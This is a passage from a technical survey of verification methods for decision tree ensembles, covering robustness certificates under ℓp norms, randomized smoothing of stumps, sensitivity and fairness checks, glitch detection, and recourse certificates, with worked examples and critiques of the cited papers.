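The user has to choose ε before training. A model trained for one ε is also large-spread at every smaller ε, so a binary search can find r* exactly up to that limit. Beyond it, the tree-wise bound is still safe but may be loose. The repaired example is large-spread only below 0.25. For the input (0.35, 0.5) at ε = 0.26, the ball reaches the −1 leaves of both T1 and T2, so the bound is −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, while the true worst margin is 0.5. To get an exact answer from the fast method at a larger ε, the user has to train a new model. The tables above describe a different large-spread model for each ε.

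ε was small in these experiments. The largest value on MNIST was 0.03, while Andriushchenko and Hein used 0.3. At 0.3, thresholds on the same pixel in different trees would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could use any one pixel.

Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining their condition with robust training, but the two would conflict at this radius. Robust boosting puts almost all its MNIST thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Thresholds in that range are at most 0.4 apart, so the condition would allow only one tree to use each pixel. The condition is also less necessary with robust boosting, because the tree-by-tree bound on 2s and 6s was already nearly exact.

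Training this way doesn't help a model already in use unless its owner is willing to replace it. Moving the model's thresholds would change its predictions, so the new model would need its own testing. The proof still applies to a single input of an ordinary ensemble if, for every feature, the thresholds inside the ball all come from one tree. Checking this condition takes little computation, and the tree-wise bound is exact for any input that meets it. But ordinary trees often split on the same features at nearly the same thresholds, so few inputs are likely to meet the condition unless ε is tiny.

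All the experiments use two classes, a limitation that the conference's reviewers also pointed out. In principle, the method could handle more classes by comparing the true class with one rival at a time, but the pooled trees of the two classes would also have to be large-spread. With ten classes and a separate set of boosted trees for each, all ten sets would have to share the available thresholds, and the usable splits would run out much sooner.

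## Why other norms are harder than ℓ∞

The fast methods for ℓ∞ all rely on each feature being able to change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. Under most other norms, the features share one perturbation budget, so changing one feature more leaves less for the rest, and a verifier has to find the most harmful way to divide the budget among them.

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the shifts, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. For any finite p above 0, a perturbation fits the budget if

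|δ1|^p + … + |δd|^p ≤ ε^p.

The ℓ0 norm counts the features that change, however far they move.

In the running example, the nearest perturbation that flips the prediction changes x1 by 0.1 and x2 by 0.3. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.3, because ℓ∞ counts only the largest change. Its size is about 0.316 in ℓ2, 0.4 in ℓ1, and 2 in ℓ0, which counts the features changed.

For the same ε, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls lie inside the ℓ∞ ball, so an ℓ∞ certificate covers them too. But *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that ε cannot be large in ℓ∞. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 1 can turn one black pixel white or shift ten pixels by 0.1 each, while an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

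### Single trees and merging

Verifying a single tree is no harder under other norms than under ℓ∞. The nearest point of a leaf box is the same under every norm, because each feature moves just far enough to enter its interval. The norms differ only in how they combine these gaps into a distance. With a gap of 0.1 in both features, T3's −0.5 leaf is 0.14 away in ℓ2 and 0.2 away in ℓ1. Wang and colleagues show that exact verification of one tree still takes linear time in its number of leaves.

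The merging method must be modified for ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, leaves that overlap in pairs and each touch the ball must share a point inside it, because the ball is itself a box. An ℓ1 ball is not a box, so this can fail. In the running example with an ℓ1 radius of 0.35, the boxes of T1's +2 leaf, T2's −1 leaf and T3's −3 leaf overlap. They lie at distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 from the original input, so the attacker can reach each one separately, but the nearest point in all three is at distance 0.4. The ℓ∞ check would accept this combination, with its margin of −2, although no input in the ball reaches all three leaves.

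Wang and colleagues therefore intersect the boxes first, then measure the distance from x to the intersection and discard it if that distance exceeds the budget. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, but adding up the groups' worst values now gives a looser bound, because each group can use the whole budget. At an ℓ1 budget of 0.35, the merged pair T1 and T2 can fall to 1 and T3 can fall to −3, which gives a bound of −2, while the true worst margin is 0.5. Merging this pair certified the full r* in ℓ∞, but in ℓ1 it certifies a radius of only 0.3 out of a possible 0.4.

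### Stumps become a knapsack problem

For stumps, the exact ℓ∞ method searches each feature separately, which is not possible when features share a perturbation budget, as they do under other norms. Wang and colleagues prove that exact verification of stump ensembles under the ℓp norm is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and infinity.

Their proof starts from the knapsack problem. Each item has a weight w and a value v, and the task is to decide whether some set of items weighs at most C in total and is worth at least D. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature. Crossing its threshold takes a shift of w^(1/p), which uses up w of the budget after raising it to the power p, and lowers the margin by v. The margin at x is D, and ε is C^(1/p). The attacker can bring the margin down to zero exactly when items worth at least D fit into the knapsack. (The printed proof is careless about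 inputs that land exactly on a threshold. Placing the thresholds below x, where equality already counts as crossed, fixes this.)

Knapsack is hard because the items differ in both weight and value. In ℓ0 every changed feature has weight 1, so an attacker who may change k features picks the k that can lower the margin most. The verifier finds the largest possible drop for each feature, sorts the drops and subtracts the k largest from the margin.

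For instance, in the repaired example from the previous section, T2's threshold is 0.1 and T3 splits only on x2, so T3 is equivalent to two stumps. At x = (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 5. Changing x1 can lower it by at most 3, and changing x2 by at most 4. Changing one feature therefore leaves a margin of at least 1, but changing both can bring it to −2.

For finite p above 0, Wang and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the answer up one feature at a time. Let D(b, j) be the lowest total that the first j features can give with a budget of b. For ℓ1,

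D(b, j + 1) = min over s from 0 to b of [D(b − s, j) + C(s, j + 1)],

where C(s, j + 1) is the lowest total that the stumps on feature j + 1 can give when that feature moves by at most s. The paper prints this recursion for all p, but subtracting s from b is right only for ℓ1. Other norms have to subtract p-th powers.

With an ℓ1 budget of 0.35, the repaired example has three splits of the budget worth considering:

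- Spend it all on x1: the total is 1 + 1 = 2.
- Spend at least 0.3 on x2: the total is 4 − 3 = 1.
- Spend a little over 0.1 on each: the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The worst margin is 0.5, so x is robust. In ℓ∞ at 0.35 it would be −2.

Budgets are real numbers, so the program rounds them to a grid. It rounds in the attacker's favour, in effect leaving one grid step per feature uncounted, so the result is a safe lower bound on the margin. A finer grid tightens the bound but requires a larger table.

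### How well the bounds worked

Wang and colleagues tested the program on ensembles of 20 stumps, trained for ℓ∞ robustness with Andriushchenko and Hein's method. The table gives robust test errors in percent. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ columns use the same ε, and in the last column the attacker can change one feature to any value.

| Dataset | ε | ℓ1, exact | ℓ1, dynamic program | ℓ∞, exact | One feature, exact |
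|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 10.94 | 10.94 | 10.94 | 95.62 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 35.06 | 35.06 | 35.06 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10.45 | 10.55 | 11.35 | 16.35 |
| MNIST 1-5 | 0.3 | 3.30 | 3.35 | 4.09 | 4.50 |
| MNIST 2-6 | 0.3 | 9.64 | 9.69 | 8.63 | 26.43 |

The dynamic program came within 0.1 percentage points of the MILP solver everywhere and ran 40 to 120 times faster. This was an easy test, though. The ordinary ℓ∞ check already certifies nearly as many inputs at these values of ε, and on two datasets exactly as many. (The last row contains a mistake somewhere, since the ℓ1 error of a model can't exceed its ℓ∞ error at the same ε.)

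For ensembles of 20 trees, merging trees in groups of up to nine matched the exact ℓ1 error on four of the five datasets and missed it by 0.2 points on the other. It was 2 to 8 times faster than the MILP solver. These tests also used the ε from the ℓ∞ training.

The last column shows that, on the two medical datasets, a model trained to withstand small shifts in every feature almost always fails when one feature changes freely. The ℓ∞-trained stumps for breast-cancer also had a robust error of 99.3% at a larger ℓ1 budget of 1. Training on the dynamic program's bound instead lowered this to 35.8%. On MNIST 2-6, the same change lowered the robust error from 44.2% to 33.5% but nearly doubled the ordinary error, from 3.9% to 7.7%.

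### Large-spread training does not remove the difficulty

Attacks on different trees of a large-spread ensemble never conflict, but under norms other than ℓ∞ they must still split one perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues' construction has one stump per feature, which makes it large-spread, so their proof also shows that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard for finite p above 0.

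Calzavara and colleagues give their own proof, starting from the subset-sum problem: given m positive whole numbers, does some subset add up to exactly G? This is a knapsack problem in which every item's weight equals its value. For ℓ1 the construction is as follows:

- Every feature of x has the value ζ = 1/(m + 1), and the label is −1.
- The stump for the number s gives 0 if its feature is at most s, and s otherwise.
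- The ensemble predicts +1 if the sum is at least G, and the attacker's budget is G.

Crossing the threshold at s uses just over s − ζ of the perturbation budget and adds s to the sum. A successful attack must add at least G, and the budget limits the sum of the chosen numbers to at most G + mζ, which is less than G + 1. Since the numbers are whole, their sum is exactly G. Conversely, any subset that sums to G uses slightly less than G, so the attack stays within the budget.

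For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, ζ is 0.25. When G = 8, an attack can succeed by crossing the thresholds for 3 and 5, which uses just over 7.5 of the perturbation budget. When G = 7, that attack exceeds the budget, and crossing only the threshold for 6 adds too little to succeed, so x is robust.

The extension to p > 1 does not work as printed because it raises the thresholds to the power p instead of taking pth roots. For example, with the numbers 3 and 4, G = 5 and p = 2, it puts the thresholds at 9 and 16 and sets both the budget and the target to 25. Crossing both thresholds takes an ℓ2 perturbation of about 18, which is within the budget and reaches the target, even though no subset of 3 and 4 adds up to 5. If the required shifts are instead (s − ζ)^(1/p) and the budget is G^(1/p), the ℓ1 argument works unchanged, so the theorem is true for these norms.

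Large-spread forests that vote escape the problem: since every tree counts equally, taking the cheapest ones first gives the exact answer under any norm.

#### The knapsack algorithm

For boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues adapt the standard dynamic program for knapsack. Its table stores the largest total gain the attacker can get from the first i trees with a budget of q. For each new tree, the attacker either ignores it or moves the input into one of its leaves, which uses up the p-th power of the distance to that leaf. These powers can be added across trees because no two trees require changing the same feature.

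The table needs whole-number budgets, so the algorithm multiplies perturbation sizes by a power of ten and rounds them if necessary. Take the repaired example with an ℓ1 budget of 0.2, or 20 units of 0.01. The attacker can lower the margin by 3 in T1 and by 1.5 in T3, and each change requires just over 10 units. T2's bad leaf and T3's −3 leaf are out of reach. Making both changes would slightly exceed the budget, so the true worst margin is 5 − 3 = 2. If the algorithm rounds each requirement down to 10, both changes fit and the computed margin is 0.5, which is lower than the true value but still positive, so it certifies x.

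This algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time grows with the size of the numbers, not just their number of digits. For ℓ1, each extra decimal place makes the table ten times wider.

It was fast in practice. The table gives results for the strongest attacks tested, with times in seconds for 500 inputs. The MILP solver ran on an ordinary model of the same size as the large-spread one.

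| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust accuracy: ordinary | Robust accuracy: large-spread | MILP | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 features | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% | 23 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ1, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% | 39 | 4 |
| MNIST 2-6 | 3 features | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% | 23 | 1 |
| MNIST 2-6 | ℓ1, 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% | 46 | 4 |
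| webspam | 3 features | 99% | 96% | – | 79% | 902 | 2 |
| webspam | ℓ1, 0.004 | 99% | 96% | – | 89% | 424 | 5 |

Large-spread models were sometimes less robust than ordinary ones here, which Calzavara and colleagues attribute to the large-spread models' smaller size. The large-spread condition is also stricter for ℓ0. A changed feature may take any value, so no distance between thresholds is large enough, and therefore two trees can't share a feature.

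### The conflict at p = 0

Wang and colleagues find that ℓ0 verification is easy for stump ensembles, whereas Calzavara and colleagues state that it is NP-hard for large-spread boosted ensembles. Both could be true, since the second proof uses deep trees. In that proof, each number s in the subset-sum problem becomes a tree that tests s different features in a chain, and only the leaf at the end gives a gain of s. An attacker must change s features to get that gain, so finding a successful attack amounts to solving the subset-sum problem.

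The trees in the reduction from subset-sum can be exponentially large in the length of the input. A 30-digit number, for example, needs a chain of around 10^30 questions. Calzavara and colleagues argue that the reduction is still polynomial because only one leaf per tree matters, but the tree must contain every question on the path to that leaf. If the numbers are small enough for the trees to have polynomial size, subset-sum can be solved in polynomial time.

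An attacker never needs to change more than d features, so the ℓ0 table in their own algorithm needs at most d + 1 columns, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble. The hardness claim for p = 0 therefore can't be right unless P = NP. This result doesn't extend to deep trees that share features. Kantchelian and colleagues' 3-SAT construction stays hard in ℓ0, because an attacker who may change every feature can reach every assignment.

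| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 | Finite p above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Stump ensemble | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Large-spread, majority vote | linear | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread, boosted | linear | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Smoothing stumps without sampling

Randomized smoothing avoids the search for a worst case by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the original, or base, classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so a clear majority can't disappear at once. If the majority class has probability q > 1/2, the smoothed prediction is constant within a radius R:

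- for ℓ1, with noise uniform between −λ and λ in each feature, R = 2λ(q − 1/2)
- for ℓ2, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, R = σΦ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function

For most models q can't be computed exactly, so the usual method estimates it from about 100,000 noisy copies of each input, with up to a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all of these copies get the same label, a small fraction of other noisy copies might not, so the ℓ2 radius that can be certified is at most about 3.8σ.

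*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) computes q exactly for stumps. It groups the stumps by feature, as in the ℓ∞ method. The noise is independent across features, so the groups' outputs are also independent. For each group, the probability of each output is the probability that the noisy feature lands in the matching interval. A dynamic program then adds the groups one at a time and keeps the probability of every possible total. The number of totals could grow exponentially, so the method first rounds the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 steps. The rounded stumps are the deployed model, so the rounding introduces no error into the certificate.

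In the repaired example with λ = 1, both noisy features are uniform between −0.5 and 1.5. The x1 group gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 4 with probability 0.25. The x2 group gives −3 with probability 0.35, and otherwise 1 or −0.5. The total is negative only when the groups give 1 and −3, which has probability 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.2625. So q = 0.7375, and the certified ℓ1 radius is 2 × 0.2375 = 0.475.

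The original ensemble's prediction flips just beyond an ℓ1 distance of 0.4. At (0.61, 0.2), for example, it predicts −1, while the smoothed classifier still predicts +1. The certificate is correct but holds only for the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use that classifier for predictions.

The method works for other norms that have a suitable noise distribution with independent features. It also handles categorical features, such as occupation, without adding noise to them. It finds the k most harmful categorical changes, as in the ℓ0 method for stumps, and shifts the distribution of totals by their combined effect before computing q. This guarantees that the prediction survives any set of up to k categorical changes together with any numerical shift within R.

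Horváth and colleagues tested this on census and credit data, averaging certified accuracy over the two classes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, models that used both numerical and categorical features had certified accuracies of 29.3% on the census data and 19.2% on the credit data, even with two categorical changes allowed. Models that ignored the categorical features had 27.4% and 17.7%. At a radius of 0.25, the models without categorical features did much better.

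On purely numerical data, the reported gains over Wang and colleagues' results are large. For MNIST 2-6 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, certified accuracy rose from 23.0% to 89.6%, and ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 96.3%. Certifying about 2,000 images with over 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds. But the models were trained differently and only one was smoothed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the verification method.

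Horváth and colleagues can extend the calculation to a single deeper tree but not to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, because trees that share features no longer have independent outputs. The calculation would again have to determine which leaves occur together. The method also gives weak ℓ∞ guarantees, because an ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only R/√d. On images with 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.8 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.03.

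## Guarantees beyond one input's neighbourhood

The certificates described so far each cover one input and the region around it. A bank might want a broader guarantee, for example that changing an applicant's sex can never change the decision, whoever the applicant is. Certifying every past applicant would not be enough, because the next one may have a combination of features that nobody had before. (A related analysis by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, which finds regions of the input space where attacks never change the prediction, serves to verify a property called resilience.)

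### Searching for two inputs at once

An ensemble is sensitive to a set S of features if two inputs exist that agree on every feature outside S but receive different predictions. The features in S may take any values, so there is no ε. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, write this as a search for two inputs, x and x′, such that

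- x and x′ have the same value for every feature outside S,
- F(x) ≥ t, and
- F(x′) ≤ −t.

With t just above 0, a pair counts whenever its two inputs get different classes. A larger t excludes pairs in which both scores are close to 0. Boosting libraries convert the score to a probability with the logistic function, so setting t = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)) requires one input's probability to be at least 0.5 + p and the other's to be at most 0.5 − p. For p = 0.15, t is about 0.62.

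In the original running example, no change to a single feature can flip the prediction at (0.5, 0.5), but the ensemble is still sensitive to each feature. The inputs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1) differ only in x1 and have scores of −2 and 1, or probabilities of 12% and 73%. The inputs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5) differ only in x2 and have scores of −2 and 2.

Sensitivity is easy to check for a single tree by comparing each positive leaf with each negative leaf to see whether their boxes overlap in every feature outside S. For an ensemble, the check is usually much harder than certifying a given x, because it must consider every leaf, with no ball around x to rule any out, and must track two copies of the ensemble.

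### Why stumps are no longer easy

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for trees of depth 3, even when S contains a single feature. They build trees from a 3-SAT formula much as Kantchelian and colleagues did, but add one clause that is true only when a new variable v is true. Every input gets a negative score when v is false, but an input that satisfies the original formula gets a positive score when v is true. Changing v can therefore change the prediction exactly when the formula has a solution.

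This proof does not work for shallower trees, because the puzzle has a fast algorithm when each clause has two conditions. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing proof for stumps, starting from the subset-sum problem. Each number u gets its own yes-or-no feature and a stump that outputs u for yes and 0 for no. One more stump, on the feature being tested, outputs −k − 0.5 for no and −k + 0.5 for yes, where k is the target sum.

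If the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and k = 8, answering yes for 3 and 5 gives a total of 8, and the last stump then moves the score from −0.5 to +0.5. If k = 7, every possible total is at least 1 away from 7, so the last stump can't change the sign of the score.

Certifying one input under ℓ∞ is easy for stumps because a verifier can treat each feature separately. This doesn't work for a sensitivity check, which tests whether changing only the features in a set S can flip the prediction. The features outside S must together bring the score close enough to zero for the features in S to make it either positive or negative, and choosing each feature's value separately can't guarantee that.

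In the repaired example, where every tree can be split into stumps, x1 adds between 1 and 4 to the score. Changing x1 can flip the prediction only if x2 contributes strictly between −4 and −1. One of x2's three possible contributions is −3, so the ensemble is sensitive to x1. Finding this takes three checks because x2 is the only feature outside S, but a hundred such features would have an enormous number of combinations.

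Varshney and colleagues also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for stumps if the number of features outside S is bounded, because an algorithm can then try every combination of their values. If S contains all the features, it only needs to compute the highest and lowest possible totals. For trees of depth 3, the problem is NP-hard even when S contains all the features.

The subset-sum proof relies on numbers with many digits. If the leaf values of a stump ensemble are multiples of a moderately small step, a table of all reachable totals gives the answer quickly, much as it does in the smoothing method of Horváth and colleagues. The 3-SAT proof for deeper trees still applies under this restriction, because its leaves take only two values.

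### From pseudo-Boolean constraints to a faster MILP

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear constraints on yes-or-no variables. Each threshold has one variable for x and another for x′, and the two must be equal if the feature is outside S. Each tree node also has two variables, which record whether x and x′ visit it. An input that visits a node must then visit the yes child if it satisfies the node's test and the no child if it doesn't.

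The encoding multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor α and rounds them to whole numbers. It rounds up for x, whose score must be high, and down for x′, whose score must be low, so rounding never excludes a valid pair. If the solver finds no solution, the ensemble is not sensitive at the chosen t. If it finds one, each score may miss its target by up to (K + 1)/α, where K is the number of trees. In the experiments, α was ten times the number of trees and t was 0.62. The error was therefore at most 0.125, and every reported pair did change class.

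The table gives the average time to test one feature, with a one-hour limit. Ahmad and colleagues compared SensPB with their own implementation of an earlier SMT encoding.

| Ensemble | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s |
| cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s |
| MNIST, two digits, robust | 50 | 6 | 15 s | over 1 hour |
| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 8 | 331 s | over 1 hour |
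| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | over 1 hour |

SensPB also reached the time limit for some features of the last two models. A two-input search with Veritas timed out or ran out of memory on the three largest models.

Varshney and colleagues used the MILP formulation of Kantchelian and colleagues, with two copies of every variable. This formulation alone was slower on average than SensPB. Their tool, SViM, adds two constraints and an objective to it.

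The first constraint sets a leaf's two variables equal if its path never tests a feature in S, because either both inputs reach such a leaf or neither does. In the running example with S = {x1}, this applies to T3's −3 and +1 leaves. The two scores must differ by at least 2t, and these leaves contribute equally to both, so the second constraint requires the remaining leaves to account for the whole difference.

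Every valid pair already satisfies both constraints, so adding them excludes no valid pair. They can rule out fractional solutions that would otherwise slow the solver down. In tests that left out parts of the encoding, the constraints made the solver up to ten times faster, and nearly all of the speedup came from the second one.

The objective maximises the difference between the two scores. Any valid pair would answer the question, but the objective guides the solver's search.

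On 1,103 two-class tests that took at least a second, SViM was about five times faster on average than SensPB and eight times faster than the plain two-copy MILP. It finished every test within an hour, while SensPB timed out on 205 and the plain MILP on 153. For models with several classes, which SensPB can't handle, SViM was about 15 times faster than the plain MILP, which timed out on 256 of the 538 tests.

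The abstract says that SViM scales to "up to 800 trees of depth 8", but no model in the experiments had both. The models with 800 trees had an average depth of 4 or 5, and the two-class models of depth 8 had 60 trees.

SViM became faster as S grew from one feature to five. Varshney and colleagues explain that most of the search takes place over the features outside S, and there are fewer of these when S is larger. A larger S also makes a valid pair easier to find, which may have contributed to the speedup.

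### Pairs that could be real people

A sensitive pair can be correct but of little use. On the Adult census data, the plain search showed that a model was sensitive to sex by finding an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has both a large capital gain and a large capital loss. A bank could reasonably dismiss this result because it would never see such an applicant.

Varshney and colleagues steer the search towards realistic inputs in two ways. One replaces the objective. For each feature, it computes the share of the training data that falls between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. It then looks for the pair of inputs with the highest product of these shares, as if the features were independent. (The MILP adds up logarithms, because it can't multiply variables.)

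The other method uses an SMT solver to find boxes that contain no training data, then excludes those boxes from the MILP's search. Each box restricts at most three features, and each model has at most 1,500 boxes.

Changing the objective affects only which pair the solver returns, so an answer of "no pair exists" still covers the whole input space. Excluding the empty boxes limits that answer to the rest of the space, and a future input could fall into one of the excluded boxes.

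The average distance from the training data to the nearest pair fell from 0.57 with the plain search to 0.31 with the boxes, 0.26 with the new objective and 0.17 with both. For the Adult model, the combined method found a self-employed 46-year-old who works 50 hours a week and has no capital gains or losses.

Even this pair isn't entirely realistic, because the relationship field is "husband" for both inputs, including the one whose sex is female. The distance covers only the features outside S, so it can't measure a mismatch between sex and relationship. Sensitivity is also limited as a test of fairness, because a model that passes for sex could still treat men and women differently through the relationship field, which the test holds fixed.

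### How much of the input space is sensitive

A single pair shows that an ensemble is sensitive somewhere, but not how much of the input space is affected. Naik and colleagues therefore count sensitive regions with a tool called XCount. The regions are the cells of the grid formed by all the thresholds in the ensemble, so the running example has nine cells.

A region is sensitive if another region exists that

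- has the same answer to every question about features outside S,
- differs in at most d answers about features in S, and
- has a score that differs by more than a chosen gap, G.

The distance d counts thresholds, not how far a feature moves. With S = {x1} and d = 1 in the running example, x1 can move only to a neighbouring interval. The scores in the nine regions are:

| | x1 ≤ 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | x1 > 0.6 |
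|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≤ 0.2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| x2 > 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

With G = 3, only the step from 0.5 to 4.5 exceeds G, so XCount would count two of the nine regions. Both have positive scores, so the predicted class does not change between them. The predicted class does change in the top row, but those regions don't count because their scores differ by exactly 3. XCount measures large changes in the score, a different property from the one SensPB and SViM check.

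#### Decision diagrams

XCount stores functions as algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram is like a decision tree that tests yes-or-no conditions in a fixed order, but it stores identical parts only once. Two diagrams can be added or subtracted directly, and counting the combinations of test outcomes that lead to a given result is fast.

The simplest approach adds all the trees into one diagram, makes a second copy with separate variables for the features in S, and subtracts one from the other. It then counts the regions with a large enough difference. For bigger ensembles, the summed diagram doesn't fit in memory.

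XCount avoids this by solving a separate subproblem for each pair of settings of the features in S that differ in at most d answers. Fixing the settings makes many branches of the trees unreachable. For each tree, XCount subtracts the version under one setting from the version under the other, then sums these differences over all trees. If a tree never tests a feature in S, its two versions are identical and their difference is zero.

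In the running example, one subproblem compares x1 ≤ 0.4 with the middle interval. T1 does not change, T2 contributes a difference of 3, and T3 adds 1 more when x2 > 0.6. The other subproblem compares the middle interval with x1 > 0.6, where only T1 changes and the difference is always 3.

#### Merging the counts

The subproblems can overlap. With G = 2, each of the two subproblems above yields six sensitive regions, but the three in the middle column appear in both. Adding the counts would give 12 regions instead of nine.

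XCount keeps a random sample of the regions found so far. Before adding a new subproblem, it removes any sampled region that also belongs to that subproblem, then draws a fresh sample from the subproblem at the current sampling rate. Each region's chance of being in the sample therefore depends only on the last subproblem that contains it. When the sample gets too large, XCount discards about half of it at random and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it estimates the number of regions by dividing the sample size by the sampling rate.

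The user chooses a relative error and a failure probability. Naik and colleagues prove that the probability of the estimate differing from the true count by more than the chosen error is at most the chosen failure probability. They set both to 10%, which limits the sample to about 6,600 regions, regardless of the total number.

The XCount evaluation used 3,194 problems from ten datasets, with XGBoost models of 10 to 100 trees and limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. XCount solved 1,552 problems. The exact counting tool Ganak solved 721, the approximate counter ApproxMC solved 579, and the single large diagram solved 153. Where Ganak found the exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it.

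XCount still failed on just over half of the problems. Its success rate fell below 50% for models with more than 400 distinct thresholds, and the largest MNIST model had 4,597. SViM could check for a single pair in ensembles with up to 800 trees, so counting is much harder in practice too.

XCount gives every region of the input space equal weight, however many real inputs fall in it. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might allow a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, but those regions could contain far more than 1% of the applicants. The number of regions also depends on the model's thresholds, so Naik and colleagues had to compare models with different amounts of regularisation on a common grid built from all the models' thresholds. On that grid, stronger regularisation generally gave fewer sensitive regions.

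### Glitches

Some sensitivity is intentional. If a university admits everyone above a certain grade, applicants just above and just below the cut-off will get different decisions. Rejecting grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepting 8.65 is more suspicious. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this kind of back-and-forth change a glitch.

A glitch is a set of three inputs that differ in only one feature. As that feature rises, the output goes up and then down, or down and then up. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs. In the running example with x2 = 0.1, the score goes from −2 to 1 and back to −2 as x1 crosses 0.4 and 0.6. Both jumps are 3 and the outer inputs can be just over 0.2 apart, so the magnitude can be almost 15.

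A feature can't have a glitch if the output only rises, or only falls, as that feature increases. A single tree can have a glitch, contrary to Chandra and colleagues' further claim that a glitch always involves thresholds from two different trees. For example, at x1 = 0.3, the output of T3 alone goes from −3 to +1 to −0.5 as x2 rises.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The tool Vikriti searches for one using three copies of the MILP's variables, one for each of three inputs. The constraints make the inputs differ in only one feature, order them by increasing value of that feature, and require the predicted class to change and then change back.

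Vikriti found a glitch in all 15 models that Chandra and colleagues tested, but they set the minimum magnitude so low, at 0.001, that a jump of that size across a feature's whole range would count as a glitch. Finding the largest glitch was harder, and the search reached its 5,000-second limit on five models.

One of the glitches was in a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. Within a tiny range of one measurement of cell shape, the predicted risk fell sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

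Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches identify real problems more precisely than robustness violations do. They counted a violation as expected if the training data near it had mixed labels. For a robustly trained model on ijcnn1, they found 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs. Of these, 35 were expected, 137 unexpected, and 86 had too little training data nearby to tell. The same model had 34 glitches near its test inputs, so a search for glitches alone would miss most of the unexpected violations.

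### Proving that a change will work

A robust decision may be bad for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know whether a manageable change, such as paying off a debt, would lead to approval. Researchers use the term recourse for the ability to reverse a decision through such changes. A recourse certificate has to prove that at least one allowed change reverses the decision, whereas a robustness certificate proves that none does.

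*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way to find such certificates for any tree ensemble. The algorithm goes through the trees one at a time, keeping a box of inputs that the person can still aim for and a running total called the credit. In each tree, among the branches that the person can reach from the current box within the budget, it chooses the one whose lowest reachable leaf is highest. It then shrinks the box to fit that branch and adds the leaf's value to the credit.

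Suppose the running example rejects someone at (0.3, 0.1), where the score is −2, and the two features can change by at most 0.15 in total. In T1, only the +2 leaf is within reach. In T2, the algorithm chooses the +2 leaf, which requires raising x1 to just over 0.4. The remaining change is too small to raise x2 above 0.2, so T3 gives −3. The credit is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is positive, so raising x1 to 0.41 leads to approval.

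The theorem guarantees that every input in the final box that the person can reach scores at least the credit, and that the person can reach the nearest point of the box. A positive credit therefore identifies a specific change that would lead to approval. A credit of zero or less is inconclusive, because the algorithm never revisits its choices and a different branch in an early tree might have led to approval. Proving that no such change exists requires a robustness verifier for the region the person can reach.

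Hossain and colleagues ran the algorithm on XGBoost and LightGBM models with up to 1,000 trees. It took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person, and every certificate was correct when they checked it against the original model. But depending on the model, it certified only 0.1% to 23% of the rejected people. A heuristic search, which took 41.6 milliseconds, found working changes for 9% to 73% of them.

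Search is therefore the better choice for a model already in use, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, since it also checks each change against the model before returning it. The certificates are more useful during training. CERBO updates them after every new tree and adjusts the training loss until the share of rejected people with a certificate approaches the user's target. On a sample of people rejected by models trained this way, an exact solver found recourse for 79%, the search found a working change for 77%, and the certificates covered 57%.

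## What certified robustness figures measure

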